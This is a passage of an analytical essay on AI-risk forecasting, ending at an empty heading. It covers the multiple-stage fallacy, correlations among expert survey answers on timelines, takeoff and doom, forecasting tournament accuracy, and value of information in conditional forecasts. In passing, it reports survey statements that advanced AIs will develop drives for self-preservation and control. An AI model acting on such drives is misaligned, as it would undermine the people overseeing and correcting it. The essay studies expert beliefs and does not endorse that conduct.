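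Yudkowsky identifies three errors. Forecasters may use unconditional probabilities, or update too little when they imagine earlier stages succeeding. They may overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage. They also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so splitting an event into enough stages can make it seem as unlikely as one wants. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable, because they hesitate to give a stage a 90 percent probability even when the evidence supports it.

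Updating too little can cause a large error without any single answer looking wrong. In the six-step example, the correct conditional probabilities rise from 60 to 90 percent. A forecaster who understands the chain rule but estimates 60, 65, 70, 72, 74 and 75 percent gets a product of 10.9 percent instead of 26.6 percent.

Defenders of the method reply that the chain rule is true and that careful conditioning avoids the first error. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics will work. Kaufman said that all the probabilities in his estimate were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before calling it a fallacy. One participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters used the method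 all the time.

The defenders are right about the mathematics, but careful conditioning is difficult. A forecaster who doubted the first four steps has to judge the fifth by imagining a world where those doubts were wrong and working out what else would be different. Carlsmith recognises this danger, but points out that a shorter argument or a single direct estimate can hide how many conditions must hold. A large gap between the product and a direct estimate does not show which is correct, but it is a reason to check whether the chain leaves out other routes to the outcome or the forecaster updated too little on the earlier steps.

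The direction of the bias depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report, who put the risk above 77 percent, argued that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Multiplying cautious probabilities for a long chain of steps to survival would make catastrophe look too likely, for the same reasons that Carlsmith's chain might make it look too unlikely.

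## Expert surveys: do people's answers move together?

Bates's survey gave a hint that people who assign a low probability to one step also assign low probabilities to others, but it had only 42 respondents and covered only the steps of one argument. Other surveys also cover timelines, takeoff and alignment, but their published results usually give only a median or average for each question, which is not enough to measure belief correlation.

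### What medians leave out

Suppose half of a survey's respondents expect human-level AI in 2030 and the other half expect it in 2050. Half also put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, and the other half put it at 2 percent. If everyone who expects 2030 gives the higher risk, the correlation between early arrival and risk is 1. If they all give the lower risk, it is −1. The medians, averages and percentiles for each question are the same in both cases.

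To tell such cases apart, researchers need each person's answers to both questions, and enough respondents to detect a correlation. With 44 respondents, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero, while with 300 the limit is about 0.11.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 respondents, about 15 percent of those invited, had published at six leading venues and took part in October 2023. Together they gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent.

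The dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the individual answers are still useful. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the full anonymised dataset, so anyone can calculate correlations from it. The paper's main text gives no correlations between timelines, takeoff and risk.

The survey's design limits what such a calculation could show, because the researchers kept the questionnaire short by giving most questions to random subsets of respondents. For example, only 298 people estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up tenfold within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The table uses this question for takeoff and gives rough estimates of how many people answered both questions in each pair.

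| Pair of questions | People who answered both | Weakest correlation distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and extremely bad outcomes | 1,670 | 0.05 |
| Alignment difficulty and extremely bad outcomes | 1,240 | 0.06 |
| Timelines and alignment difficulty | 790 | 0.07 |
| Takeoff and extremely bad outcomes | 290 | 0.12 |
| Takeoff and timelines | 180 | 0.15 |
| Takeoff and alignment difficulty | 140 | 0.17 |

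These estimates assume that the survey randomly assigned each question independently of the others. If it instead gave each respondent only one of two of these questions, nobody answered both. The survey also asked different respondents two other takeoff questions. An analyst who treated all three as equivalent would have about three times as many answers on takeoff.

The question format could also make someone's answers about different milestones all early or all late, because each person saw the same format throughout. Half the respondents named the number of years until a milestone had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed numbers of years. The first group put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

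Suppose the second format doubles every waiting time, and one standard deviation of opinion is also a factor of two. An analyst who pooled the formats would find a correlation of 0.2 between two dates even if people's opinions about them were unrelated. Pooling would also weaken a correlation of 0.5 between timelines and risk to 0.45. Calculating correlations separately for each format avoids both errors.

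Repeated surveys provide some indirect evidence. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The median chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years of its arrival stayed at 20 percent, and the median chance of machines vastly better than humans in the same period stayed at 10 percent. The medians for two questions about extinction did not change either. If a general feeling about AI determined all these answers, we would expect the others to have moved with the date. This is only weak evidence that no such feeling determines them, because different people took part each year and a median at a round number can hide small changes.

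Respondents also divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. Grace and colleagues conclude that a single scale from optimism to pessimism does not capture these views. However, correlations between the five answers would be misleading because the answers must add up to 100 percent. That constraint alone would make the average correlation −0.25 if all five varied equally.

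Heninger checked three pairs of questions in the 2022 survey by eye. Two paired the timing of human-level AI with the chance of a tenfold speed-up and with the chance of vastly superhuman AI soon afterwards. The other paired the chance of human-level AI within ten years with the chance of extinction through loss of control. None looked correlated, but a moderate correlation would have been easy to miss. Only 162 people answered the extinction question, and only about half of them were asked for the chance of human-level AI within ten years. With about 80 people, even a careful calculation could not reliably detect a correlation below about 0.2.

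### Clusters of opinion in smaller surveys

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct study of how opinions about AI risk correlate. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and reported how well they knew various technical concepts.

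Field found two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

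The clusters provide little evidence about when respondents expect AGI. Field's timeline question was about when people *should* build it, and someone who fears a technology will naturally want it later. The closest statement to a forecast is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a prediction about timing with a judgement about worry. Field's diagram of the clusters also includes only the statements with the strongest correlations, so it makes opinion look more orderly than a diagram of all nine would. The belief that some AIs may deserve moral concern, for instance, had little correlation with the others.

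Part of the clustering may come from differences between professions. Safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.6 out of 5 to the claim that risks are overstated and 1.3 to the claim that people can always turn AIs off. Academics gave these claims average ratings of 3.3 and 2.9. By a rough calculation, a gap of this size between safety researchers and everyone else would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the two ratings, even if they were unrelated within each profession.

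People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation and resources, tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23, the one coefficient given in the study's text). Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation. With 111 respondents, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the concept.

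Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, asked specialists how likely the future is to be drastically worse because humanity does too little technical safety research, and how likely it is to be drastically worse because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. Of about 117 people invited, 44 replied, with median answers of 20 and 30 percent. Bensinger plotted each person's pair of answers and shared the spreadsheet, but published no correlation and did not ask about timelines or takeoff.

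The post quotes comments from 19 respondents along with their answers to both questions, which have a correlation of 0.72. These respondents are not a representative sample, because people who gave high probabilities commented more often. A strong correlation is also unsurprising when the questions overlap so much. Even so, one person answered 20 percent to the first question and 90 percent to the second, because they considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient.

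Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts from the public and private sectors to judge the impact and likelihood of different features of future AI. According to the study's summary, the experts were more uncertain about scenarios with one powerful AI agent, confident that there will be many interacting agents, and more concerned about alignment failures. These results describe the group, so they do not show whether the experts who expected many agents were also the ones concerned about alignment.

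A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 experts. The shares claiming expertise in each of five areas, including governance failure and AI that pursues its own goals, add up to 256 percent, so the average expert claimed at least two and a half areas. That makes the study a promising source for comparing one person's views on different risks. In a Delphi study like this one, experts usually see a summary of the group's answers before answering again, so first-round answers would be better evidence of how opinions correlate before the group influences them.

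### The dispute over a general factor of doom

Heninger suspected that a general feeling, which the essay calls a "general factor of doom", was driving people's answers. The essay compares this to the halo effect, in which one good or bad impression of a person colours every other judgement about them. Heninger thinks forecasters should judge timelines, takeoff and the other questions separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the overall risk.

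Kokotajlo replied in the comments on Heninger's essay that timelines, takeoff speed and the probability of doom "really should be heavily correlated", and was surprised that people's views on them were not more correlated. He expected that if AGI is harder to build, both timelines and takeoff will be longer, as in Davidson's model. He thought this effect outweighed the tendency of a slow takeoff to make AGI arrive sooner. In his view, short timelines and fast takeoff both raise the risk by leaving less time to prepare.

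Richard Korzekwa, one of the researchers behind the AI Impacts survey, agreed that one underlying view could explain several pessimistic answers. Someone may believe that current research will lead to AGI by default and with little warning. That person has reason to expect short timelines, fast takeoff, difficult alignment and poor coordination. But Korzekwa listed four other beliefs that pessimists often hold and that this view does not obviously support:

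- Warning shots, meaning serious but limited AI accidents, will not improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Someone will put large resources into building AGI even in the face of serious efforts to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, which does only particular tasks, hardly matters strategically.
- The cost of computing power will keep falling at about its past rate.

Kokotajlo agreed that these four should in theory be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff, and that someone should test how strongly they are correlated in practice. If beliefs about warning shots are as strongly correlated with beliefs about timelines as beliefs about takeoff are, something other than the arguments about AGI is probably connecting them.

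The belief about computing costs is the most doubtful item on the list, because cheaper computing brings AGI forward in most timeline models. But at the growth rates given earlier, someone who expected costs to stop falling would expect effective compute to grow only about a sixth more slowly, which is a small difference compared with the disagreement about how much compute AGI needs.

A small survey could test the prediction. If a general factor produced a correlation of about 0.5 between beliefs that should correlate at only 0.1, around 45 respondents would usually be enough to tell the two apart. A strong correlation would still not prove that mood was responsible. Korzekwa pointed out that someone might believe that aligning anything is difficult, including institutions and civilisations, which would be a reason to hold some of the four beliefs. Heninger also suggests checking whether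 people who are pessimistic about AI are pessimistic in other fields. Arguments about AGI would not explain a correlation between forecasts of AI risk and forecasts of, say, the effect of warming on the Asian monsoon.

Another participant, leogao, said that many of Heninger's questions are different ways of asking about the same underlying model, so the answers should be correlated. But leogao's own answers were mixed. leogao expected that making an AGI accept correction would be hard but teaching it values would not, and that good rules for AI research would be fairly easy to design but hard to enforce. Unlike a general mood, a coherent model can produce both optimistic and pessimistic answers.

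Another possible explanation is that people's pessimism depends on which solutions they favour, rather than on their mood. One commenter suggested that climate experts who favour cutting emissions see geoengineering as a competitor, and that AI researchers who favour technical alignment work may be pessimistic about regulation because they see it as a competitor too. If so, people should be pessimistic about rival solutions but not about unrelated facts, such as the price of chips.

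### Other reasons why answers go together

Shared reading can link opinions on separate questions. An influential essay may present short timelines, fast takeoff and hard alignment as a single story, and readers who find it convincing may adopt all three views. In a small test of the effect of reading, Field's survey gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly toward greater concern, but the changes were too small to establish that the reading had an effect. If reading does produce clusters of opinion, it probably does so over years and alongside other influences.

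Colleagues and friends are one such influence, because people who work together hear the same arguments and may face disapproval for disagreeing. If communities differ on both timelines and risk, pooling their answers creates a correlation between the two, as with the professions in Field's survey. Analysts can check for this by calculating correlations within each workplace or profession, although this may also remove some real insight that members of a community share.

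Self-selection can create a positive or negative correlation among survey respondents. Suppose half of all researchers have short timelines, half see a high risk, and the two views are uncorrelated. If 30 percent of those who hold both views respond, and 10 percent of everyone else, the correlation among respondents is +0.25. If 30 percent of those who hold at least one of the views respond, and 10 percent of those who hold neither, the correlation is −0.25.

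One researcher who ignored the AI Impacts invitation speculated in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". There is some support for the first claim, as AI Impacts found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as all invited researchers. But their opinions were similar, with 59 percent giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. AI Impacts described the survey only vaguely in the invitation, to avoid attracting people with strong views. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add in the 2025 journal version of the paper that only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Self-selection is a greater concern in Bensinger's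 survey, because the invitation went to specialists, many of whom knew the organiser's views.

People's habits in answering probability questions also make their answers move together. Some people rarely go below 5 percent, while others readily write 0.1 percent. If such a habit accounts for a fifth of the variation in each answer, answers to two questions will have a correlation of 0.2 even when the underlying opinions are unrelated. Researchers can detect this by reversing some questions, for example by asking for the chance that people keep control of AI instead of the chance that they lose it. A habit of giving high numbers raises the answer to the reversed question too, whereas real pessimism lowers it.

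Respondents may also interpret the same question differently, which usually weakens correlations. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50 percent to the second question but would have said about 15 percent on a narrower reading. In the essay *varieties of doom*, the author recalls sometimes giving a 12 percent probability of doom while feeling that the word "doom" mixed several concepts.

### AGI soon, slow change afterwards

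A large group of people expects AGI soon but also expects a slow takeoff and little risk, so people's views do not all fall on a single scale from least to most worried. Ajeya Cotra, who made the Bio Anchors forecast, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that even people relatively sceptical of existential risk now often expect AGI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that many of them also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

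To separate these views, Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each later year would bring. On the fast-takeoff view, AI improves itself for some months and then, within months or less, develops technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow-takeoff view, the transformation takes several years because the feedback loop needs automated factories and chip production as well as software. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster, or think automation will merely prevent a slowdown.

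Some of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines are more likely to have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which makes their takeoff look longer. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will transform physical technology in 2036, but one uses "AGI" for a system they both expect in 2027 and the other for a system they both expect in 2034. The first has shorter timelines and a nine-year takeoff, and the second has a two-year takeoff, even though they expect the same events. A survey could avoid creating this negative correlation by describing both milestones and asking when each will happen.

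The rest of the disagreement about risk is real. If Cotra is right that views on takeoff explain most of it, people's risk estimates should be more closely correlated with their answers about takeoff than with their timelines. The AI Impacts data could provide a first check, with roughly 290 people for the takeoff comparison. The sceptics combine short timelines with slow takeoff, whereas Cotra thinks that if takeoff is slower, automated science will probably also arrive later.

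## Forecasting tournaments and scored forecasts

Surveys can show which opinions people tend to hold together, but seldom which were right. Forecasting tournaments include questions that resolve within a few years, so the organisers can score the participants and check whether their errors on different questions go in the same direction.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about the tournament's design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

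Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next the organisers merged teams from the two groups, and finally each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their answers throughout. Everyone estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

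| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| Yearly world economic growth exceeds 15% before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| Natural causes such as asteroids lead to extinction by 2100 | 0.004% | about the same |
| Arrival of advanced AI, defined by a list of abilities | 2046 | 2060 |
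| AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the risk of extinction than about when advanced AI would arrive. If the risk accumulated evenly from that arrival until 2100, the difference in dates would make the experts' risk estimate about 1.35 times as high as the superforecasters', because the experts' date leaves 54 years and the superforecasters' leaves 40. The experts' estimate was nearly eight times as high, so most of the disagreement must concern what advanced AI would do, or how well people would control it.

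### Risk estimates, timelines and debate

Heninger suggested checking whether people who are pessimistic about AI are also pessimistic about other subjects, and the tournament comes close to testing this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that risk estimates were "highly correlated across topics", though it gives no coefficient. Participants who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from biological threats and nuclear weapons.

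A general sense that the world is fragile would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for both AI and nuclear war, so pooling the groups creates some correlation by itself. AI could also help people make biological weapons, which directly links those two risks. The way people report small probabilities may contribute too. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. Experts agreed with superforecasters about asteroids and other natural causes, though, so they were not simply more pessimistic about everything.

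Near-term forecasts of AI were much less closely related to risk estimates. The institute compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and the two groups' median answers to the shorter-run questions hardly differed. If there was a general factor of doom, it affected beliefs about danger but had little effect on beliefs about the next few years of AI progress.

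Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. As evidence, they point out that strong proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts also has a more charitable explanation, which is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores in 2024 and still disagree about whether a much stronger AI would obey anyone.

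Four months of discussion did not materially narrow the gap on risk, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. For the shorter-run questions, the organisers had too few initial answers to measure convergence. Some participants later blamed the format. One said that feedback took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Poor discussion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found that even the best near-term question would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

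### How the early forecasts scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
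| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both made forecasts that were too low, and superforecasters were further off. Both groups also seem to have underestimated spending on compute. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by 2024, and the median expert expected $65 million. Karger said in September 2024 that both figures would probably prove too low.

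Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament as a whole. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes a year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

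On average, individual participants did no better than a formula that extended current trends. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the formula.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But the study could have missed a substantial link. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero, and scores on 38 questions from several fields are a noisy measure of skill. If only a tenth of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.5 between skill and risk estimates would produce a measured correlation of 0.16. The scores are therefore a poor guide to whose risk estimates to trust, at least until the next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

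### A panel that answers repeatedly

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the Forecasting Research Institute's successor project, which began in June 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions every month or so, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can check whether someone who revises one forecast also revises others, which they could not do with a single survey.

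*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports answers from April and May. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

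In 2022, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. The definitions and participants have changed since then, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, four years of AI progress may have narrowed the gap between the groups' timelines more than four months of argument narrowed the gap between their risk estimates.

The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. That implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the older trend in METR's data. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

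The groups that expected faster progress were also more optimistic. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. Seventy percent of superforecasters expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public. A general factor of doom should produce the opposite pattern. But these are differences between group averages, and within each group the people with the shortest timelines could still be the most worried.

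Long-run views changed less than one might expect from the near-term surprises. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, and 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

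Benjamin Todd, a writer and one of the panellists, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that benchmark performance and revenue had both grown faster than most people expected.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
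| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
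| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet large | Not yet large |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

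Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. AI progress had accelerated in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then stayed on the new trend. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. On a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent may take as long as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, but he had treated it as equivalent to a rise from 10 to 12 percent.

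### How many observations is this?

The more closely forecasting questions are related, the less a long list of underestimates shows that forecasters are too cautious about AI. For example, if one method for training AI to reason works better than expected, scores in mathematics, programming and reading can all rise, and customers will pay more for the improved AI.

The table shows how much this matters for the four AI results from the 2022 tournament. It gives the chance of all four happening, based on each group's stated probabilities and assuming that one common factor links the results.

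| Correlation between the results | Chance by experts' probabilities | Chance by superforecasters' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 230 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 68 |
| 1 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 43 |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' view of AI would be almost impossible to defend. If they were perfectly correlated, all four would happen whenever the least likely one did. Superforecasters had given that one a 2.3 percent chance, so they would still have made a bad miss, but only one. Perfect correlation also weakens the case for preferring the experts. The four results were 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters' under independence, but less than four times as likely under perfect correlation.

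Adding more benchmarks from the same 18 months helps little. When averaged, twenty forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

The cause also cannot be identified from shared error alone. AI may have accelerated in a way nobody could have foreseen, so that one piece of bad luck affected every question. Or forecasters may habitually expect fast trends to flatten, in which case they will probably underestimate progress again. Todd's explanation includes some of each, a lasting acceleration in AI and a mistake in reading benchmark curves. Todd reports better forecasts after correcting for both by the end of 2025, but because the corrections were made together, it is unclear which of them mattered.

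Forecasts from separate periods would help more. The tournament's early questions mostly cover 2022 to 2024, and Todd's scoring covers 2025 and 2026, which gives roughly two periods. Two unbiased forecasts would miss in the same direction half the time by chance, while five would do so only one time in sixteen.

The errors on climate technology are evidence against a habit of underestimating all new technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides evidence against a constant bias on AI benchmarks. The median forecast in a survey about 2025 was 40 percent for FrontierMath by the end of the year, and the result was 40.7 percent. Respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software, where they forecast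 88 percent and the result was 81 percent.

The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two, in a year when most benchmark results did not greatly surprise them. Todd's own errors may have gone in opposite directions, since he forecast $225 billion of revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 and now thinks that could be too high.

### What did not follow the scenario

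*AI 2027* is useful for finding quantities that moved separately, because it made predictions about technology, business and politics in a single story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that reality had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. This figure was averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions would have given 75 percent, because seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging by category also makes sense because the seven compute predictions are likely to be right or wrong together.

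By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Results varied widely between measures. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion. The speed-up of AI research was behind, mainly because the scenario's creators had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Todd's finding that capabilities and revenue were both underestimated therefore depends partly on whose forecasts he scored, since this scenario expected very fast progress and its forecast for the research speed-up was too high.

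The scenario's largest error was on public salience, or how much attention people give to AI. The survey its makers had chosen to measure salience showed no increase. They thought AI seemed more prominent than a year before and wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. A reader replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who already care about it. Another suggestion was to leave salience out of the pace estimate, on the grounds that public attention does not change how fast AI improves. That is a reasonable way to grade timelines, but it implies that public attention can vary separately from technical progress.

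The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring compute by mid-2026. As far as Lifland and colleagues could tell, this had not happened. The related technical predictions were more accurate: the predicted Chinese lag of six months was close to the measured four, and the predicted 12 percent share of world compute still seemed reasonable. A forecaster who inferred from the pace of AI that China would start a national project would have been wrong even with accurate technical forecasts.

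Competition between American companies was also closer than expected. *AI 2027* predicted that the leader would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the grading of 2025 put the actual lead at zero to two months. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, made a similar error. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's major predictions to be on track, but its prediction that open-source models would fade to be clearly wrong.

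These cases suggest that a forecast can be fairly accurate about technical progress but wrong about concentration. However, they may not be independent evidence. In both scenarios, AI became more concentrated than it actually did, and the lead authors, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, had both worked at OpenAI. A shared expectation that one company would pull ahead in secret could explain both errors.

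## Conditional forecasts: how much one answer changes another

Two forecasters each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 at 20 percent. One would keep the catastrophe estimate at 5 percent whether or not an accident happened. The other believes that a catastrophe can only follow such an accident, and would raise the estimate to 25 percent if one happened and lower it to zero if none did. Both would give the same answers to a survey with separate questions about the two events.

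In a conditional forecast, the forecaster estimates the probability of an ultimate outcome, U, and then estimates it again assuming that some earlier event, C, has happened. The change measures how much U depends on C in that person's beliefs. Separate answers about U and C can show only belief correlation, which can be strong even if nobody would revise one answer on learning the other, as with the two camps in the first section.

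### Value of information

A good crux could change the forecast a lot and also has a realistic chance of happening. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, combine these two requirements in a measure called value of information (VOI):

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U)),

where

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

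D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p. VOI is therefore how far the forecaster expects their probability of U to move when they learn whether C happens. It cannot exceed the value of learning whether U itself happens, which is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). McCaslin and colleagues report each question's VOI as a percentage of this maximum, so that results can be compared between people with very low and very high estimates of U.

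Suppose U has a probability of 5 percent and C a probability of 20 percent. If C happens, the forecaster raises U to 12 percent, and if not, lowers it to 3.25 percent. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 3.25 = 5. With natural logarithms, D is 0.0377 if C happens and 0.0037 if it does not, so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0377 + 0.8 × 0.0037 = 0.0105.

The maximum for a 5 percent forecast is 0.1985, so learning about C provides 5.3 percent of the information that learning U would.

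The correlation between the two events is small too. Both happen with a probability of 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, compared with 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 if they were independent, and

r = (0.024 − 0.01) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16.

Yet the forecast more than doubles when C occurs. The coefficient is low partly because U is rare. Even if U could never happen without C, the correlation between events with these probabilities would be only 0.46. If each event happens when a normally distributed quantity crosses a threshold, the same forecasts imply a correlation of about 0.39 between the underlying quantities. A correlation between yes-or-no events is therefore not comparable with one between quantities such as growth rates.

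### Conditional trees

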